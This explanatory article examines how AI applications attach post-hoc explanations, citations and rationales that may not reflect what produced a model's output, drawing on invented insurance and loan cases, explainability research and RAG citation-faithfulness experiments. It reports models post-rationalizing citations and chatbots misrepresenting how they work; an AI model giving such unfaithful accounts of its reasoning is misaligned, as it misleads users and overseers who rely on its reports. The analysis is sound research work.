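# When explanations added by an AI application mislead users about the model's reasoning

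## What an AI application adds to a model's answer

Many AI products show a reason next to their output, such as a row of links under an answer, a sentence in a refusal letter, or a paragraph on how the assistant reached its conclusion. Users tend to read this reason as the model's own account of what it did. But often the software around the model generates it, sometimes after the model has finished. The reason can then be clear, convincing and even true, yet name something that played no part in producing the output.

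A model is a trained program that takes an input and returns an output. For example, a language model returns text, and a scoring model turns a loan applicant's details into a number. An AI application is the product that a company builds around one or more models. It collects the user's question, adds whatever else the model should see, receives the output and arranges what appears on the screen. Thousands of applications can use the same model.

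Two products that run on the same model can give their users quite different explanations, or none, because developers choose what to show. In its developer manual, Google promises developers "complete control over how you display sources" when its Gemini models answer with the help of web search. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a manual page on the reasoning text of the Claude models, describes a setting that determines whether developers receive a summary of that reasoning. The newer models leave it out by default.

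### An invented insurance claim

In an invented example, a home insurer runs a claims assistant. A customer reports water damage under the kitchen sink and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. The application sends these and the customer's record to a model, which returns only the word "refuse".

Because the case is invented, it can include a fact that no real customer would see. The model refused the claim because the record lists two other claims in the past three years. Without them, it would have returned "pay". The policy does not make earlier claims a ground for refusal.

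The application now needs something to show beside the refusal. Suppose it searches the policy, finds clause 14, which excludes damage from leaks that develop gradually, and shows the clause as its source. The customer will think the assistant checked the claim against clause 14 and decided the leak was gradual. If the pipe in fact burst overnight, the sensible next step is to pay the plumber for a letter that says so, and to appeal. But the letter doesn't address the real reason for the refusal, which is the customer's earlier claims. Those are still on file, so the model may well return "refuse" again, and the application will again search for a clause to show. A customer whose leak really was gradual probably won't appeal.

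The application might instead show a stock sentence: "The information you sent does not support this claim." This suggests that some document is missing or too weak. The customer may spend an evening taking new photos of the cabinet and looking for receipts, which have no bearing on the two earlier claims.

In another version, the application asks a different model to write up the decision. The customer reads that the assistant examined the photographs, noticed swelling in the cabinet base that takes weeks to develop, and concluded that the leak was gradual. This diagnosis played no part in the refusal, but some customers will accept the refusal because the inspection sounds thorough, and others will hire a surveyor to dispute the swelling. A customer might even rip out the cabinet because of the diagnosis.

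The customer would benefit from asking whether the earlier claims counted and whether they should have, but none of the three screens gives them a reason to ask.

### Where source lists come from

All three versions in the example are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a process separate from the one that produced the output created them afterward. In general, whether a source list is post hoc depends on when the search happens and what the application does with the results.

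In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, sort the common designs by how citations are added. An application can let the model answer from its training and then search for documents that support the answer. It can use RAG but add the citations through a separate search after the model answers. Or it can give the model the documents and instruct it to cite them as it writes. Wallat and colleagues call citations from a later search "unfaithful to the model by design", since the search has no access to whatever led the model to its answer. Citations the model writes as it answers can reflect its real sources, though nothing guarantees that they do.

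Adding citations after the fact is simple. *VeriCite* (2025) describes the process as generating an answer, matching pieces of it to passages by comparing the texts, and inserting citations where they match. This works even with a model that cannot cite sources itself.

Developers can also buy the matching step as a ready-made service. Google's *Check grounding with RAG* describes one that takes a finished text and up to 200 reference passages, then returns a support score between 0 and 1 and the passages that support each sentence. Given a description of the film *Titanic*, the service adds a citation to the sentence saying that James Cameron directed it, but not to the one saying that Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet starred in it, because Pitt was not in the film. The check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can run it on every reply.

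A person could type two sentences about *Titanic* into this service from memory and get back the same citations, so the citations cannot be a record of where the text came from. Google offers the service as a way to check whether a text has support, and it does that. But an application can mislead readers if it prints the results under the word "Sources", because they may take them for the material the answer came from.

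It is hard to say how much of the market works this way. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes two other designs as prevalent in commercial systems: the model places citations as it writes, or the system first selects passages and the model writes only from those. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, also includes in-between systems that start a search during writing when the text needs more evidence. *C²-Cite* (2026) mentions methods that add sources afterwards by tracing the answer back through signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns (roughly, how strongly it drew on each part of its input). A source added afterwards can therefore be one the model used, but a search based on the finished text alone can find such a source only by luck.

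Users can rarely tell from the screen which of these designs an application uses, but company help pages give some hints. In 2024 Google told users of Gemini's "double-check" button that the link it offered was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". As of October 2026, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* refers to "sources and related content", which implies a weaker connection to the response than the button's label, "Sources", does. Asking the chatbot may not settle the question either, because Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, and gives citing sources as an example.

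### Stock sentences and second models

A templated reason is a prewritten sentence that the application selects or fills in. The practice predates modern AI. US health insurers explain refused or reduced payments with codes from a shared list, X12's *Claim Adjustment Reason Codes*, whose first entries are dated 1995. Code 50 covers services "not deemed a 'medical necessity' by the payer". Code 150 covers bills where the payer finds that the information submitted does not support the level of service, which is close to the stock sentence in the invented case.

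The application needs a way to choose a sentence from the list based on the model's output. Sometimes it uses a hand-written rule. With a scoring model, it may use a feature attribution, which is a score for how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP and LIME are two well-known methods for computing these scores. In the insurance case, a good feature attribution would rank the two earlier claims highest. If the list has no sentence about earlier claims, the application sends the customer the closest one available.

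US credit rules address this problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002* gives lenders a sample checklist of reasons for refusing credit, such as "Length of residence" and "No credit file". It adds that a lender does not meet its duty by ticking the closest reason if that was not the factor it used. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

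A second-model explanation comes from a model other than the one that gave the output. Many current models write a chain of thought (also called a reasoning trace), which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. The second model may receive this text and shorten it into a reasoning summary. Anthropic, for example, has a different model write the summaries and never returns the raw text. Alternatively, the second model may receive only the input and the output, and write a rationale that would make sense of them.

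The difference is large for the insurance customer. If the first model's chain of thought mentioned the earlier claims, a summary might include them or leave them out. A rationale writer that received only the photographs and the word "refuse" has no information about the earlier claims, so it will base its explanation on the photographs.

### Three questions that look like one

When the customer reads clause 14 under the refusal, opens the policy and finds the clause there word for word, it is natural to feel that the refusal checks out. The customer has in fact settled one question out of three:

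- Is the output right? Here, does the policy allow the insurer to refuse this claim?
- Is the content of the explanation true? Here, does the policy contain clause 14 as shown?
- Did the thing that the explanation names produce the output? Here, did the model refuse because of clause 14?

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that "Explanation accuracy is a distinct concept from decision accuracy." It also separates both from whether the audience understands the explanation, since a system can give reasons that everybody understands but that do not reflect how it reached its output.

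An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The paragraph about the swollen cabinet is highly plausible but not faithful. Phillips and colleagues leave room for short explanations that give the critical point and skip the detail, so a faithful explanation may not need to be complete. "Refused because of two earlier claims" would be faithful enough for the customer, even if the model also gave a little weight to the size of the bill.

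Most combinations of the three answers are possible. In the first four rows below, the application shows clause 14 and quotes it correctly. In the last row, it shows a reporting deadline from last year's policy.

| What happened | Output right? | Content true? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak was slow, and the model refused because of clause 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The leak was slow, but the model refused because of the earlier claims | Yes | Yes | No |
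| The pipe burst; the model misread the photographs and applied clause 14 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pipe burst, and the model refused because of the earlier claims | No | Yes | No |
| The pipe burst; the model applied last year's 14-day deadline, though the current policy allows 30 days and the customer reported on day 20 | No | No | Yes |

"Content" here means only the text of the clause or deadline. An explanation that also described this customer's leak as gradual would be false in the third and fourth rows.

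In the second row, the explanation is unfaithful even though the refusal is right and the clause is real and applies to the leak. Wallat and colleagues give a smaller example. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model answers Berlin from what it learned in training, then cites a document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalization, which means settling on the answer first and attaching a fitting source afterwards. The citation is correct because the document supports the sentence, but they consider a citation faithful only if the document also influenced the answer. A reader who sees "Berlin" and a link cannot tell whether it did, just as the insurance customer sees the same screen in the first row and the second.

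The questions also differ in who can answer them. Anyone with the policy can check the clause. An outsider can also work out whether the refusal is right, though this takes more work and perhaps the help of a plumber and an ombudsman. The customer cannot find out from the policy, the photographs or the screen whether clause 14 produced the refusal. The insurer could try to find out by running the claim again without the two earlier claims and seeing whether the answer changes.

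An insurer could reasonably argue that, for a single claim, a correct refusal with an applicable clause is good enough, whatever went on inside the model. The argument is weaker once people use the explanation to judge the next case. Suppose an employee reviews the assistant's refusals before they go out. After fifty refusals, each with a fitting clause, the employee may conclude that the assistant reads policies well and stop opening the photographs. The assistant then wrongly refuses a burst pipe claim from a customer with two earlier claims, and clause 14 appears on the screen as usual. If the employee approves that refusal, this is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The habit of following an automated aid instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias. The two do not always occur together. An employee with the habit does no visible harm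 as long as the assistant is right, and a conscientious employee who checks everything can still be misled by a persuasive clause.

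## Why an explanation written afterwards can be wrong

The three screens in the insurance case misled the customer because the software behind them had no information about why the model refused. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of complex models must be wrong somewhere, even if developers derive them carefully from the model's outputs.

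Rudin uses "explanation" for a second, simpler model that imitates a "black box", a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If the imitation matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. So wherever developers still need the black box, the imitation must differ from it on some inputs, and there it misdescribes the black box. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and someone who receives a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust any of these explanations.

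Others argue that explanations should not be distrusted just because they are sometimes wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to scientific models, which leave things out but still teach scientists something, provided that the scientists know where the simplification is inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept that any simplification will fail on some inputs, and ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of whether it is perfect. Both arguments make sense for a researcher who can test the explanation against the model, but a loan applicant who gets a one-sentence explanation in a letter does not know where it fails.

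### A loan refused by postcode

Even an imitation that matches the model's outputs closely can be wrong about the reasons. In another invented case, a lender uses a secret scoring model from an outside company. Unknown to the lender, the model refuses everyone who lives in certain postcodes and approves everyone else. To produce reasons for its letters, the lender's application looks for a simple rule that fits the last 100 decisions. People in the refused postcodes tend to owe more, so the rule it finds is to refuse anyone who owes more than 40% of their annual income.

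| | Model refused | Model approved |
|---|---|---|
| Debt above 40% of income | 36 | 6 |
| Debt of 40% or less | 4 | 54 |

The rule gives the same decision as the model in 90 of the 100 cases (36 refusals and 54 approvals). One of the 36 refusals is Dana's. She earns £28,000 a year and owes £14,000, or 50% of her income, and her letter gives debt as the reason. Over the next year she pays off £350 a month, which cuts her debt to £9,800, or 35% of her income. She applies again from the same address, and the model refuses her again.

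The rule's errors extend beyond the 10 cases where it disagrees with the model. The letters that cite debt went to the 36 people for whom the rule and the model agree, and all of them give the wrong reason. The 90% measures how well the rule predicts decisions about people as they are now, but Dana needed to know what would happen if she changed something. Debt has no effect on any of the model's decisions, so paying hers down only moved her from the group of 36 to the group of 4.

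Rudin describes a real dispute with the same structure. The news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a secret model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It fitted a simpler model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history vary with race in the data, so the simpler model could depend on race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Dana's lender could truthfully write that most people it refuses have high debts, since 36 of the 40 did, without promising her anything.

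### Explaining one case at a time

An explanation may not need to fit the whole model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which tries to describe only how a model behaves near the case in question. They concede that only the full model is likely to be completely faithful, and ask instead for explanations that are "locally faithful".

For Dana, LIME would create many altered copies of her application, get the model's decision on each, and give more weight to the copies closest to the original. It would then fit a short list of factors to those decisions. Formally, it picks the explanation *g* that minimizes L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the model, L measures how badly *g* matches *f* in the neighborhood π, and Ω penalizes complexity. The model would still refuse copies with less debt but would approve some with a different postcode, so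 LIME should rank postcode as the most important factor. The lender's rule didn't show this because the AI application fitted it to real customers, whose debts and postcodes are correlated.

"Refused because of your postcode" can be a true explanation of Dana's refusal however the model treats other people. The reply to Rudin is right on this point, because her argument only rules out a perfect simple copy of a complex model. True statements about one decision can also be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host".

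It is hard to decide how far "near" extends. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, point out that an explanation covering only the case itself is trivially right and adds nothing to the decision, while one covering every case would replace the model. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if a model behaves erratically even close to the case, LIME may have no faithful explanation to offer. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits and showing users the estimate.

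Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit for models of tabular data, such as loan records, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of models the reader considers possible and keep those that would make the same prediction for this case. A useful explanation should narrow the set further, so they call an explanation informative only if the models that also match it form a less complex set than those that match only the prediction, or Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict). Rad is Rademacher complexity, roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

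Several common methods fail this test if the reader can assume nothing about how smoothly the model behaves. For example, an explanation might give the model's slope at Dana's application, meaning how quickly her score rises or falls as each input changes. If nothing limits how sharply the slope can change, a model with that slope could still give any score to an applicant who owes one pound less. SHAP also fails if the model could be a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) of any depth. The explanations become informative if the developer guarantees that the model is simple or smooth enough, or that the explanation holds for all applications close to Dana's. Real models may well be simpler or smoother than the worst cases in the proof, but Dana cannot learn that from her letter.

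She might hope to check the letter by comparing it with other people's. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the smaller the region each explanation covers, the more decisions an auditor needs. If a region holds one applicant in 100,000, a campaign group that collects 100,000 letters can expect to find about one other person in it. When a model uses many inputs, regions are often far smaller. The researchers conclude that an auditor would need more access to the model.

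### What human ratings measure

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers cannot measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Raters can judge only whether an explanation makes sense to them, which is plausibility. They would score Dana's letter highly, since high debt is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. A letter that named her postcode would be faithful, but they would probably give it a lower score.

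Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't test whether the explanations are accurate, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would still misrepresent what the model relied on.

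Researchers can still use human participants to measure simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's output on related inputs. The result depends heavily on which inputs the researchers choose. Someone who learned the debt rule would predict 90 of the original 100 decisions correctly, but would wrongly predict an approval for Dana's second application.

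Suppose the lender tries different styles of letter and keeps the one customers rate highest. When the model's real reason is sensible, a letter that states it accurately can also be plausible, and the ratings do no harm. But letters that state an odd or embarrassing real reason score badly, so the lender drops them. After a few rounds, the letters will be better at giving reasons customers accept, with no pressure to give the real ones. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it, though developers can also build explanations to deceive.

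Training can have the same effect. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples that people wrote. The component learns what a good human explanation looks like, but this doesn't guarantee that its explanations match the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a model's prediction about a defendant. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails.

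### How people explain their own choices

*Aligning faithful interpretations with their social attribution*, a follow-up article by Jacovi and Goldberg, argues that people read human behavior into a model's explanation. They may therefore treat it much like a person's account of a decision, though people can also be wrong about their own decisions.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. A similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, also found an effect of position.

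In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When asked for their reasons, hardly any mentioned the word pairs. Instead, students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide".

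The most relevant study for AI explanations is by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Participants read a job application and rated the applicant, while the researchers varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants then estimated how much each detail had influenced them, and outsiders who had not read the application guessed how such details would influence someone. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a response by working out what would plausibly cause it, which an outsider can do just as well, and not by consulting a record of what went on in their minds.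 A second model that receives only the first model's input and output can likewise only work out plausible causes.

These experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The detergent experiment can't show that any particular student gave a false reason, because about half of the students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. Critics have also disputed the statistics in the job application study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Even if that is right, Dana needs to know the cause.

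In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) caught people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by the most generous count. Some gave reasons that could not have caused their choice, because they described features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found the explanations after swaps as confident, detailed and emotional as those after real choices. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) got similar results with jam and tea, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

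The trick gives people false evidence about what they chose, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary explanations are wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested more ordinary choices, such as which home to rent. In five studies, the researchers inferred from people's choices how those people had weighed the options, and compared this with how people thought they had weighed them. People's accuracy varied a lot, but it was often high, and better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

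The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which one patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the snow. Yet *Creative brains* recounts that when the experimenter asked about the shovel, the patient explained that it was for cleaning the chicken coop, instead of saying that he didn't know. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere acts as an "interpreter" that makes sense of incomplete information. However, *Visual integration across fixation* cites growing evidence that the separation is not absolute, and that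 these patients can report seeing objects anywhere in their visual field.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The patient with the shovel is the closest human parallel to an application that adds reasons afterwards. The part of his brain that spoke knew which picture he had picked, but not what had prompted the choice. Morris and colleagues found that most people are better placed to explain their choices. A separate explainer in an application, like the rationale writer in the insurance case, has only the information developers pass to it, so it could name any other cause only by guessing.

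The human studies show that people can give a fluent, confident reason with little or no access to the real cause. The studies' numbers do not apply to software, because they depend on human memory and on the particular tricks and questions used. An application could do much worse than the participants, or much better if its developers give the explainer a record of what the model used.

Software is also easier to test than people. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups, because nobody can make the same choice twice without remembering the first time. Dana's lender, like the insurer, could run her case again with one detail changed, and repeat the test if the model's answers vary. The lender would then have evidence about Dana's refusal in particular, which no experimenter could get about a single shopper's choice of stockings.

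### When a justification is enough

Critics may ask too much of explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that medical experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgments, and that we rely on them anyway. It cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they were given highlighted images as well as the AI's output. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that this gain does not establish that the highlights were faithful. But a radiologist can look at the highlighted area and judge whether there is a lesion. The highlight then serves as a justification, a reason for accepting the output. People can check that reason on its merits, whatever caused the output.

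A justification is enough if the user only wants to know whether the output is right, the user can check the reason, and the reason, if true, adequately supports the output. For example, a reliable page that lists Berlin as the capital of Germany confirms that answer even if the model never used the page. Clause 14 in the insurance policy supports the refusal only if the leak was gradual, so the customer would have to check that as well as the clause.

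Hatherley and colleagues also describe how justifications fall short, using the example of a manager who rejects a technical upgrade and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The lack of money may be a good reason to reject the upgrade, but it can't guide anyone's actions, because the manager would still reject it if the money were available. Dana's letter has the same defect. Her lender could reasonably defend refusing someone who owes half her income, but paying off £4,200 brought her no closer to a loan.

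Anyone who wants a different outcome next time therefore needs to know what caused this one. A regulator who suspects that a lender is excluding certain neighborhoods also needs to know the cause of each refusal, because a good justification for each one could hide the pattern. The employee who reviews the insurance assistant's refusals needs to know what caused them to judge how far to trust the next one.

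The lender could make Dana's letter true by approving anyone whose debt falls to 40% of income or less. The lender would then be deciding by the debt rule and could drop the secret model. This is close to Rudin's recommendation to use a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. But that evidence comes from neatly structured records, so it is less help to an insurer whose assistant has to read a plumber's invoice and photographs of a leak.

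## Tests of whether cited sources shaped the answer

Researchers test whether a cited document shaped an answer by altering the document, asking the model the same question again, and checking whether the answer or the citation changes. Dana's lender could similarly find out what caused her refusal by changing one detail of her application and running it again.

Citations found by a separate search after the model has answered need no test, because they cannot have shaped the answer. It is harder to tell when the model cites sources as it writes, or selects its evidence first and then writes from it. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) note in *Citation Failure in LLMs* that selecting the evidence first ties the answer more closely to the sources, but is slower and costs more because it takes several calls to the model.

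Buchmann and Gurevych also distinguish corroborative attribution, which gives readers evidence for a statement, from contributive attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the output. Their benchmark measures corroborative attribution. It requires a model to cite a relevant document even if the model could have stated the fact without it, so a model that answered entirely from memory and then found the matching documents could get a perfect score.

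### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document is one of those that the application retrieved and gave to the model.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document had a causal effect on the claim.

In their notation, *s* is the marked text, *c* is the claim behind it, and *A* is the set of retrieved documents. A citation (*s*, *a*) is faithful if the cited document *a* is in *A*, supports *c*, and causally affected *c*. They separate the marked text from the claim because models often attach a citation to only a few words. For example, the marked text might be "Carl Weathers", while the claim is that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.

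Most evaluations stop at the second condition, citation correctness. The third is hard to observe, so Wallat and colleagues derived two more concrete requirements from it. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. They tested only the requirement about irrelevant documents because they thought testing the other would require a better understanding of the model's internals than anyone had.

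### Planting the answer in the wrong document

The test used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. Wallat and colleagues chose a model that writes its own citations because it had a better chance of being faithful than a post-hoc design. They took 1,444 questions from real users and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model a question and five passages from Wikipedia, and recorded the answer and its citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages.
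2. They copied the marked words onto the end of a different document. In this case it was a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now broke off with "at a time when that Carl Weathers".
3. They asked the question again, with the doctored document among the others.
4. If the same words appeared in the new answer, they checked whether the model cited the doctored document for them.

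The model answered "Carl Weathers" again, citing the same two passages and also the one about Nixon. That passage still had nothing to do with *Rocky*, so the researchers took the extra citation as a sign of post-rationalization, meaning that the model already had its answer and searched for passages containing those words.

They planted words in three kinds of documents. The last column is a recalculation from their counts.

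| Where they planted the words | Cases | Same words came back | Model cited the planted document | Share of answers where the words came back | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random document from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| A document the model had cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

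Random documents attracted far fewer citations than documents on the right topic. Command R+ therefore wasn't simply citing every document that contained the words.

### What "up to 57%" measures

The paper's summary includes the claim that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure comes from 273 of the 476 cases in the table. The researchers provoked all 273 citations by altering documents they had picked because the model had not cited them, so the figure does not measure how often the citations that users normally see are unfaithful.

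The planting test doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because that would require testing each citation in a sample from unaltered answers. In the *Rocky* example, both original citations may well have been faithful, and the model may only have been careless in adding a third. The test can also miss post-rationalization, since a model might answer from memory, cite a genuine passage that agrees, and ignore the planted words.

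The 57% also excludes the 226 cases in which the model did not repeat the original words. Wallat and colleagues discarded these because they could no longer compare citations for the same statement. Across all 702 planted cases, the model cited the doctored document for the same statement 39% of the time. It may also have cited that document for different words in some of the discarded answers.

The researchers also checked whether the doctored documents really contained the claim. They repeated the question from each of the 273 cases with fewer documents. When the model had only the documents it had originally cited, it produced the statement 111 times (41%), which the researchers found surprisingly low. When it had only the doctored document, it did so 57 times, though they had expected almost none. The model may have already known some of the answers or taken the planted words as a hint.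 Small changes to the input can also change an answer's wording considerably, which makes it hard to be sure what caused any one citation to move.

### Running the test without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They ran the model with and without the planted words and subtracted one rate from the other:

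Attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

Here "cite" means that the model cites the document in question. The subtraction removes cases where the model would have cited that document anyway.

The researchers also allowed only one citation per sentence, so a planted document could be cited only in place of another. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger passage was still available.

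For their main measure, the researchers planted words in a retrieved document that the model had not cited. The control rate is zero by construction because removing those words restores the original input exactly, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. The model therefore returns its original answer, which did not cite that document.

The citation followed the planted words in 52 of 371 cases (14.0%) on Natural Questions, the dataset that Wallat and colleagues used. It did so in 29 of 319 cases (9.1%) on QAMPARI and 64 of 433 (14.8%) on HAGRID, which also draw on Wikipedia, and in 25 of 864 (2.9%) on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. But like the 57%, these rates measure how often a citation moves when someone plants words. They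 also vary too much between datasets for a single figure to describe the model.

### Does the control undermine the earlier result?

The control makes a big difference for documents that the model had already cited for another statement. On RAGTruth, Khan and Bhuyan found that without the planted words, the model cited the document somewhere in its answer in all 623 cases, because they had selected documents that the answer already cited. Planting the words slightly reduced this number, to 558 cases, or 90%. Without the control, that 90% would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

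This criticism doesn't apply to the 290 citations in the earlier study, because Wallat and colleagues counted a citation only if the model attached it to the same statement. When Khan and Bhuyan counted similarly, the model cited the doctored document in 67 of the 623 cases with the planted words and in 1 case without them.

The control might also have lowered the earlier figure for random documents, since a model could cite an out-of-place document for reasons other than the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan found that this happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%. If Command R+ behaves similarly, the planted words caused nearly all of its 116 citations of random documents.

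Their other objection is more damaging. Wallat and colleagues kept only the answers in which the original words came back. Khan and Bhuyan found that the words come back in 60–74% of answers even when nobody has planted anything, because the model wrote them the first time. The words' reappearance is therefore not evidence that the planting worked, and dropping the other answers raises the reported rate. This is a reason to prefer 39% to 57%, though neither figure is the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

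### Training on correct answers

Some developers use reinforcement learning to train models to run their own searches before answering, rewarding the model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. Khan and Bhuyan tested three of these search agents, all built from the same Qwen model. The table shows how often each agent's citation followed the planted words.

| Dataset | Qwen, before this training | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
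|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, and on RAGTruth its increase of 3.0 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That result weakened under other ways of counting.

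The likely reason is that the reward depends on the answer, so an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage loses no reward. However, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more. On Natural Questions, it would probably have detected a change if training had cut the rate from 14% to 7%, but not if training had cut it to 11%.

To give every model the same evidence, the researchers turned off the agents' own searches and supplied five passages. Agents that choose their own sources might cite them differently. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

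### Post-rationalization or obedience?

In these tests, a model may cite a doctored document because it is following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to answer using only the numbered passages. One doctored passage, about the Joker, contained the words "Heath Ledger plays the". A model that takes its instructions literally could reasonably treat this passage as giving the answer. It might even have used the passage when it answered the second time. The new citation would then be faithful to the second answer but would be little evidence about the first. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

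The objection is strongest when the planted phrase is long and the document is on the right topic. It is weaker for the Nixon passage, since "Carl Weathers" at the end of a speech is no evidence about who was in *Rocky*. But Command R+ cited random documents like that one the least, and the 57% comes from relevant documents, where obedience is more plausible.

A model that follows its instructions can still mislead users. In the Heath Ledger case, the model had a passage that fully supported the answer but chose one that only contained some of the words. Ordinary search results also contain pages that repeat a name or phrase without supporting the claim. If the model cites such a page, a user might reasonably assume that the model found the answer there.

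### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to see what triggers a citation. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and short factual questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?"

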